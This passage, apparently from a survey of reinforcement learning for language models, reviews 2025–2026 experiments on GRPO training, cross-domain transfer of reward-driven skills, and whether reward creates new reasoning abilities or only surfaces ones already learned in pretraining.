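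Training can also start with a model that has learned many of those regularities from human data. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies AdA's basic method to a language model. The model plays several episodes of a game, keeps the earlier ones in its context, and learns from the reward from all of them. Its training games include Minesweeper and Blackjack, and its test games include Mastermind and maze navigation. These games have less in common than two XLand tasks do, but a language model has almost certainly read about all four. If it does well at Mastermind, the reward may have taught it to experiment, or it may be using strategies that people had already written down.

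## Reward-driven training of language models across domains

A language model can attempt almost any task described in text, because its pretraining text covers subjects as varied as shops, kitchens, algebra and chess. Researchers can therefore train it with reward in one domain and test it in a very different one.

### One update with a verifiable reward

In the simplest case, an episode is one question and one answer. The model writes the answer token by token, and its policy is the set of probabilities from which it draws each token. A program then checks the finished answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call such a reward verifiable. The objective is the average reward over questions x and answers y, where θ stands for the model's weights:

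J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

A common way to pursue this objective is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and the program scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The group average replaces the critic's estimate used in earlier policy-gradient methods, so training doesn't require a value function.

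Suppose a model gives one of three answers to 17 × 6, and the eight samples happen to match its probabilities exactly.

| Answer | Probability before | Samples | Reward | Advantage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 25% | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 39% |
| 112 | 50% | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 38% |
| 96 | 25% | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 22% |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73. If each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score, then an update with a learning rate of 1 changes the score by the sum of the advantages of that answer's samples, divided by eight. The score of 102 rises by 0.43, while the score of 112, the most common mistake, falls by 0.29 and the score of 96 falls by 0.14.

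Real updates are far smaller. A real answer may also have hundreds of tokens that all share one advantage, so if the answer happens to end correctly, its bad steps become more likely along with its good ones.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one success in only 8% of groups, compared with 94% if it solves the problem 30% of the time. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on only easy, only medium or only hard programming problems. The model improved slowly when trained on hard problems. It improved quickly on easy ones but then showed signs of overfitting. Medium problems gave the best balance.

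### What carries over to another environment

The same method works for agents that act over several turns. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, in five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and BabyAI is a grid world. In SearchQA the agent answers factual questions and can use a search engine, in TextCraft it makes Minecraft items, and in ALFWorld it does household chores. The table gives the scores of the larger, 7-billion-parameter model after training in one environment at a time.

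| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

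Training the larger model in one environment raised its score there by 41 points on average, and its score in the four unfamiliar environments by 3.4. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments. BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step, accounts for about three fifths of the larger model's total gain in unfamiliar environments. The average gain across the four test environments other than BabyAI was 1.7 points.

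Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The best transfer between environments was from SearchQA to WebShop. In the transcripts, the untrained agent tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the key details, which may explain the improvement. Training in other environments helped less on ALFWorld, which answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens." Xi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to ALFWorld's strict rules and sparse feedback.

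Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score by almost two thirds. The same training nearly doubled the smaller model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4, but made it worse at ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues think the larger model's agent had come to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions, which WebShop doesn't provide. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the smaller model improved on WebShop.

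Results are similarly uneven on tasks with images. Gym-V is a collection of 179 visual environments, most of which a program can generate in endless variations. Meng, Du and colleagues (*Gym-V*, 2026) trained a model on one category of environments at a time and held out two environments in every category for testing. The table gives the change from the untrained model's score, in percentage points.

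| Trained on | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithms | **+0.9** | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | **+16.7** | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | **+6.6** | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | **+0.1** | +8.4 | +3.5 |
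| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | **+9.0** | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | **+6.9** |

The bold entries in this table are much less impressive than those in the previous one, probably because they also measure transfer. For example, a model trained on graph problems was tested on unfamiliar kinds of graph problem, and it barely improved. Training on puzzles improved performance on logic problems slightly more than training on logic did.

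Geometry has the three most harmful entries, apart from a tie at −0.3. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry tasks reduce to reading a single quantity off a picture, which encourages a shortcut that fails when a task needs several steps. They conclude that broad training transfers and narrow training can hurt, and they rank the categories by the sum of each row's positive entries. Cognition comes first with 33.1 and geometry last with 17.1. But this sum includes each category's gain on itself. Without that gain, cognition drops to fifth out of six, partly because it was the easiest category to improve by training on the others. Geometry is still last, so the evidence against narrow training is more robust than the evidence for any particular broad category.

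Transfer was more erratic in games with many turns. Training on 2048, Minesweeper or Sokoban raised the score on FrozenLake, a small navigation game, from 0.3 to between 26 and 45. Training on FrozenLake itself raised that score to 97.7 but lowered the score on 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5.

### Maths as the easiest target and the hardest

Experiments with reasoning questions have produced conflicting results about mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, on 5,000 questions from one of four domains. The logic questions were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The maths test was MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and the science test was GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

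| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at the start | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Maths | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

Maths scores improved by 18 to 26 points whichever domain the model trained on. In logic, the model reached about 97% after training on logic, but no more than 33% after training on any other domain.

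The low starting scores make the transfer hard to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a model that scores 10% is probably often giving answers in a form the checker can't read. The model still scored below chance after training on maths, so some of the improvement probably came from formatting its answers better.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the same base model on MATH500 and found a starting score of 71.6%, not 40%. They varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately. The questions came from competition maths, a web collection covering many subjects (mostly scientific and technical), or open-ended conversations. The reward came from either a verifier, which checked the final answer, or a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. They used PPO, an older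 policy-gradient method with a critic, instead of GRPO.

In the table, HumanEval measures programming. For the last two columns, another language model judged open-ended responses against those of a reference model.

| Questions and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
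| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Gains in maths and code hardly depended on the training questions or the type of reward. A model trained only on conversation, with no reference answers, did about as well on MATH500 as one trained on maths. The quality of open-ended responses stayed low when the reward came from a verifier, but with a reward model it rose as the training questions became more conversational.

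Yin and colleagues also checked whether the maths gains came from better formatting. Correct reasoning in the wrong format accounted for only 1.8% of the base model's responses, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%. On this evidence, transfer to maths seems real but adds only about 6 to 8 points, and much of the larger gain that Yang and colleagues measured may come from how they scored the untrained model. Yang and colleagues' figures for trained models also vary. In a later comparison in their paper, the maths-trained model scores 82.8% on MATH500 and the logic-trained model scores 88.1% on logic.

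The open-ended scores may also overstate a model's ability, since training it to score well with one automatic rater may raise its scores from others without improving its answers. The ranking held when a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared three of the models, and when the scoring discounted length and formatting. Those checks rule out some simple explanations, but the judges could still favor the same features as the reward model.

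### What a proven bound adds

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports that maths is the best domain to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other domains. The paper's main aim was to prove a minimum score on new questions from the same source as the training questions.

The proof relies on compression. If a very short description captures everything that training changed, the change can't contain many memorised answers. Ignoring smaller terms, the guaranteed score is the training score minus

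√(C × ln 2 / 2m),

where C is the length of the change in bits and m the number of training questions. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with rewards, then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting just 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For maths the whole change took 7,726 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 questions, that costs about 8 points. A change of a million bits would cost 87 points and leave almost no guarantee. After all the penalties, the guaranteed scores in four domains were 6 to 11 points below the measured ones.

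This guarantee says nothing about other domains. To study those, Zhu and colleagues tested each student on 4,096 labelled questions from another domain, with 64 answers to each, and subtracted a margin for sampling error:

(1 + √(1/64)) × √(ln 40 / (2 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.024.

Their cross-domain bounds are therefore ordinary test results minus about 2.4 points. Even so, the bounds were above the base model's score for nine of the twelve pairs of domains. Training on maths helped with programming, general knowledge and database queries, and its bound for general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model. Training on other domains did little for maths. The worst bound, after training on database queries, was 4.0 points below the base model. If the 2.4 points were not also subtracted from the base model's score, the measured drop was roughly 1.6 points.

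The 25.9-point figure calls for some caution because the checker looked for a final answer inside a box in both maths and general knowledge. A model trained on maths had therefore also practised the format of the general-knowledge test, whereas one trained on database queries had practised a different format.

The conflict over maths as a target has several possible explanations. Zhu and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and allowed only a tiny change to its weights. Their maths questions were also much harder than MATH500, ranging up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the base model solved about a quarter of them. The results of Yin and colleagues on AIME, a difficult American competition, suggest that difficulty is at least part of the explanation. Training on maths with a verifier raised the base model's score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while training on conversation raised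 it to 11.7%. Perhaps almost any training helps a model with moderately hard maths, but it needs practice at maths itself to improve on the hardest problems.

### Does transfer follow what pretraining covered?

Yang and colleagues explain their results by proposing that the base model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, somewhat less science, and little that resembled the logic and puzzle tasks. If so, reward in any domain can activate mathematical ability, but the model has to learn logic from logic questions. The researchers did not measure what the pretraining data contained, so this remains a hypothesis.

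The speed of the maths gains supports it. With only 1,000 conversation questions, Yin and colleagues had already raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 76.4, and 5,000 brought it to 79.2. Open-ended quality was still climbing steeply at that point. A thousand conversations can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so most of what it needed must have been there already. (Whether reward ever adds abilities that the base model lacked is a separate question.)

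Factual questions fit less well with the idea that skills transfer best to whatever pretraining covered best. Pretraining text is full of facts, but in the experiments of Xi and colleagues, training in other environments never raised either model's SearchQA score by more than about 2 points. They report that skills transferred most readily to TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little background knowledge, and this is almost the reverse pattern. Both accounts could hold if reward improves general habits, such as working step by step or searching sensibly, and those habits help only where the model isn't short of particular facts or held back by strict rules.

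A target's starting score might also matter more than its share of the pretraining text. In Gym-V, cognition and logic started above 30% and improved after every kind of training, while graphs and algorithms started below 4% and barely changed. FrozenLake is an exception: it started at 0.3 and gained at least 25 points from each of the other games.

The results also depend on the model. When Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 machine-written programming problems to 25,000 real ones, maths scores improved for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, but not for Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with transfer depending on prior knowledge, but the models differ in many other ways. A proper test would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of mathematics and then give them the same reward training. Most of the evidence comes from small Qwen models, so it is hard to tell whether the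 findings apply generally or result from peculiarities in one company's data.

### One domain after another, or all together

A general model has to learn new domains without forgetting earlier ones, and results on this also differ. Xi and colleagues trained an agent on WebShop and then on TextCraft. It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly higher than an agent trained only there, while its WebShop score went from 86.5 to 86.3. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them, with some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

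Yang and colleagues found much more interference. A model trained on science and then maths dropped from 38.3% to 25.4% in science, about the score expected from guessing. A model trained in the opposite order reached 40.8%. The following table shows how three domains combined.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
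| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

In the third row, the model did badly at logic even though it was trained on logic last. Forgetting can't explain that, so the earlier training must have made logic harder to learn. Mixing the domains avoided the problem and gave the best scores in science and logic, but a slightly lower score in maths.

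One possible reason for the disagreement is that the five agent environments have very different commands and observations, which may help a network keep its behaviours separate, whereas maths, science and logic questions all require reasoning followed by a short answer. The starting models also differed. Xi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, which may be less likely to lose the ability to answer in the required form. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

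Training order also affected performance in unfamiliar environments. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than one trained in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from detailed to sparse feedback acts as a curriculum.

### More environments instead of more questions

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks under the same rules, and building environments whose rules differ in ways the agent can notice, such as new commands or new feedback. In their view, agents need the third to cope with unfamiliar rules. The paper reports no experiments, but the distinction matches the finding that transfer was strong to WebShop's harder tasks and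 weak to other environments.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search online for real services and write working simulations of them, each with a database and a set of tools. Xu, Wang and colleagues built 85 such environments in areas like travel, finance and office work. They trained Qwen3 models first by imitation and then by reward, and compared them with models from two rival systems, AWM and EnvScaler. The last two columns give scores for multi-turn conversations on BFCL, a test of tool use.

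| System | Environments | Training tasks | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 42.3 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 | 49.0 |

The number of environments is a poor predictor of results when the environments come from different systems. AWM had six times as many environments as EnvFactory but did worse with both models.

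Xu and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 50 and 75 of their environments. BFCL scores rose with each increase for all three model sizes, but the step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85. They describe this as diminishing returns and suggest that later environments may overlap with earlier ones. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if every environment were equally useful. The larger sets probably also contained more training tasks.

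A good part of the improvement came from imitation. When Xu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained with reward alone, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 33.5 to 41.4 on BFCL, compared with 48.5 under the full procedure. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, reward alone lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 32.3 to 29.1. The full procedure raised that model's overall τ²-Bench score slightly, to 33.7, but lowered its score on the telecommunications part from 21.9 to 13.2.

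The cleanest evidence for variety comes from Sancaktar and colleagues, who kept the number of problems fixed. One version of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on 20,000 problems that all asked it to write a program from a description and examples. Another trained on 5,000 problems of this kind and 5,000 from each of three further environments:

- predict what a given program will output;
- find an input that makes a program produce a given output;
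- find a valid input that makes a program fail a test.

The model with varied training did clearly better on maths, which neither version had practised. On new programming problems, it did slightly worse when given one attempt but better when given ten attempts and only one had to be correct. The model trained in a single environment kept improving on easy problems while getting worse on medium ones, which varied training avoided. By contrast, increasing the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 had brought little benefit.

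This resembles the robot experiment in which practice with more kinds of object helped more than practice in more scenes. The result is good evidence that variety can help more than volume, though it compares only one environment with four, and all four are about short programs. It can't show how far the benefit would extend with hundreds of unrelated environments, or whether maths would have improved as much in a model that had seen less maths in pretraining.

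## Whether reward creates abilities or draws out existing ones

A language model that scores higher after training with reward may have learned something new, or it may just be more likely to give correct answers that it could already give occasionally. If reward only makes existing answers more frequent, the breadth of these models comes from pretraining, and training them on more rewarded tasks would make them more reliable but not much more general.

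### Counting what a model can solve at all

Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100. (In practice, researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of them would include a success, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).)

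Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of attempts. After RL, it solves half of the problems on 80% of attempts and never solves the other half.

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

Almost anyone would prefer to use the trained model, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

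Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they mainly compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to the AIME competition. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on maths problems with images gave similar results.

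The table shows one of their own training runs, on Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training, the model solved slightly fewer problems within 256 attempts than it could at the start, even among the problems it had practised. But three of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model on the new problems.

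On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23 its base model solved. This is strong evidence against this kind of training having given the model new mathematical abilities.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that every reasoning path of the trained models already existed in the base model. Their direct evidence is limited, because they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions for only 16 responses to each of two problems. "Existed" is also imprecise, since a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. It is more useful to ask whether someone sampling from the base model could find the solution in a feasible number of attempts.

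### ProRL and longer training

One possible reply is that these training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 method, runs RL for much longer. It penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and periodically resets that copy so that the model can keep exploring. Its developers argued that prolonged training can let a model solve problems that the starting model could not, even with extensive sampling.

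Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this claim question by question. Four of them also helped develop ProRL, so the paper is unlikely to be biased against it. The team gave ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models and their starting model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts each per question, depending on the benchmark. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both solved another 2,388.

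Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts may or may not succeed in a given test. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain a ratio of 1 to 3.6.

The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% to the starting model's 40%. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts shown. Longer training therefore seems to extend what a model can solve on some tasks, though overall the model loses more than it gains.

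*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. That makes sense, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the same weights and could erase a rare solution.

A replication also found little expansion from ordinary RL. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, and average pass@256 fell by 0.5 points. They then added help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, a model first imitated the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, then trained with reward. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. Reward can evidently build on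 new ideas once a model has them, but here those ideas came from a teacher. For generality, this is closer to learning from human data than to AlphaZero's discovery of new strategies in Go.

### Learning to combine known skills

All these results come from areas such as maths and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead looked for new abilities in an artificial task, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters. For example, one function might reverse a string and another might repeat its last letter, so applying them in order turns "cat" into "tac" and then "tacc". They tested whether a model that knew both functions could learn to predict the result of applying them in sequence.

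RL on single functions made the model good at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. RL on simple combinations taught it to combine functions, including in unseen pairs and in longer chains than any it had trained on. This ability carried over to a different task if the model already had that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict text from the same data, without reward, produced none of these effects.

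Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only where the base model already does well with many attempts. A model that can already solve nearly everything in 256 attempts has little room to show a new ability. This is a fair criticism of easy benchmarks, but it does less to explain the Omni-MATH results in the table above, where about 30% of problems remained unsolved.

Later work on real maths partly supports this. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on two separate maths skills made models good at each, but rarely enabled them to solve problems that required both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with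 40.3% after ordinary RL.

The model could have made that last gain by becoming more reliable at single problems, without learning anything about combining them. If a model solves each problem in a chain independently, raising its accuracy per problem from 74% to 89% raises its accuracy on chains of three from about 40% to about 70%. Yuan and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because their model did well on single functions after RL and still failed to combine them.

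Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguished the ability to combine operations in new structures from the ability to handle longer expressions. In their task, Countdown, a model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. Expressions can have the same number of operations but different structures, such as (a + b) × (c − d) and a − (b ÷ (c + d)). After RL, models succeeded with structures they had not trained on. But they learned balanced expressions like the first before deeply nested ones, and expressions nested to the right, like the second, remained difficult.

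The composition results are the most encouraging in this debate for generality. A model that can combine skills needs to learn far fewer of them, since 25 functions give 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 chains of three. But the model still needs the basic skills, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiment it learned those before RL began.

### Experiments with known pretraining data

Nobody can rule out that an ordinary base model's pretraining text contained the supposedly new skill. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem needed a known number of arithmetic operations and had a setting, such as a zoo or a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

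In a model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved first attempts on such problems but never improved pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared if the training problems were too easy or far too hard.

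They then varied how much of the pretraining text used a second, rare setting, including only its simplest problems, which had two operations. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, later RL in that setting failed. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations. Reward could therefore greatly extend the length of the reasoning, but only if pretraining had included enough of the setting. If this holds for larger models, pretraining largely determines how many subjects a model can learn from reward, and reward helps determine how far it gets in each.

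Zhang and colleagues also found that, for the same total computation, some extra text training on the harder problems before RL worked better than RL alone. On the hardest problems, the best split still used most of the computation for RL.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, most directly rebut Yue and colleagues. Their model learned an artificial language whose rules replace a group of letters with a single letter. In RL, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. A 256-token limit made the harder problems impossible to finish by applying one rule at a time.

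At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had invented shortcuts that combined more than one rule in a single step. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model could go straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained only single-rule steps, so the model can't have copied these shortcuts. Easier problems, which made up 60% of the training mix, provided successes to learn from at the start.

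Shortcuts still depended on the pretraining data. They appeared reliably only if the data often contained several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps was not enough.

The token limit slightly weakens this result. With more space, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems step by step, so the new ability was partly doing familiar work more compactly. But people also extend what they can do by compressing several steps into one, and a second experiment suggests that the shortcuts were not just memorised strings. In it, Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits. After RL, on seven of nine test circuits, it correctly used one kind of shortcut that the training had never demonstrated or required.

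Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) came to a more sceptical conclusion in *Select and Improve*. They taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or with a random mix of the two, and then used RL on longer puzzles. Models that knew only one method did not discover the other, and they levelled off at about 50% to 60%. The model that knew both learned which method suited each puzzle and reached at least 95%.

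These two results may be compatible. A shortcut in the letter language differs only slightly from steps the model already knows, so the model can find it by accident and is rewarded immediately. Working backwards is an entirely different procedure, and the model gets no reward for completing half of it. This is the sparse-reward problem again, and it suggests that models learn new abilities from reward most easily when those abilities are close to ones they already have.

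### Lucky guesses and answer formats

Pass@k can overstate a model's ability, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly get it in 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model's answers tend to vary more than a trained model's, so luck probably helps the base model more as k grows. That could produce the kind of crossing that Yue and colleagues found.

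To check for lucky guesses, they read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 (leaving out an ambiguous case) and 4 of 6. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, though these samples are small. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that false acceptances could affect their own results, which involve far more attempts.

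The answer format can also distort comparisons, as it probably did for some of the cross-domain maths gains. Training may raise a score just by teaching the model to write its answer in the format the checker requires.

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reward, and tested it on ordinary maths problems. The RL column gives the result for a simple pass-or-fail reward.

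| Test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 82% | 88% |

The model's score rose from 13% to 65%, but 42 of the 52 points came during the imitation stage. Zouak and colleagues attribute part of the jump to format, since the base model often did not follow the answer template. On GSM8K, where it already followed the template, imitation brought no improvement and RL added about 6 points. That 6-point gain is a much better guide than the 52-point rise to how much reasoning ability transferred from practice with counterexamples.

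On a pass@k curve, format problems make RL look better at small k, mostly by lowering the base model's score at one attempt. They matter less at large k, because a base model given hundreds of attempts will usually get the format right at least once. Lucky guesses make the base model look better at large k, so the two effects together could exaggerate the impression that reward only draws out abilities the base model already had.

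### Does it matter if reward only draws out abilities?

For practical purposes, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time can't do it unless someone can check a hundred answers. Small failure rates compound over many steps, so raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% would raise its chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. Reward could therefore make a model competent at many long tasks without teaching it any new steps. By practical definitions of general competence, that would be a real gain, even though the model learned the individual steps in pretraining.

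The answer affects how far reward-driven learning can go. If reward can only select among solutions that pretraining made fairly likely, training will eventually run out of them. But if reward can also combine known steps into new procedures, training can use those procedures to build others.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would start with two models trained from scratch on several artificial subjects. Both would learn the basic steps of every subject. Model A's data would also include a few complete solutions that combine those steps. A program would replace every such solution in model B's data with the same amount of text about single steps.

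Before RL, the researchers would measure how likely each model was to produce a valid solution. Sampling can't measure rare successes well, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%. But they can calculate the exact probability that a model assigns to any particular text, and in an artificial language they could add up these probabilities over many valid solutions.

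Both models would then receive the same rewards in one subject only. A checker would verify every step, and a generous length limit would let the models finish without shortcuts. Copies of each model would be trained only to imitate their own successful attempts, to test whether reward adds anything beyond repetition.

| Test after RL | If reward only draws out solutions | If reward also builds them |
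|---|---|---|
| Combined problems in the rewarded subject | Only model A improves much | Both improve, though B may take longer |
| Problems whose solutions had negligible probability | Stay unsolved | Some become solvable |
| Combined problems in the other subjects | At most, A improves | Both improve |

The letter language already comes close to model B on the first two tests, and the result favoured the view that reward creates abilities. The third test matters most for generality because it measures whether practice in one subject teaches a way of combining steps that works in others. The closest evidence so far is the transfer between tasks that Yuan and colleagues found, but they did not control the original pretraining data of the model they started from.

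## The case for continual learning without human data

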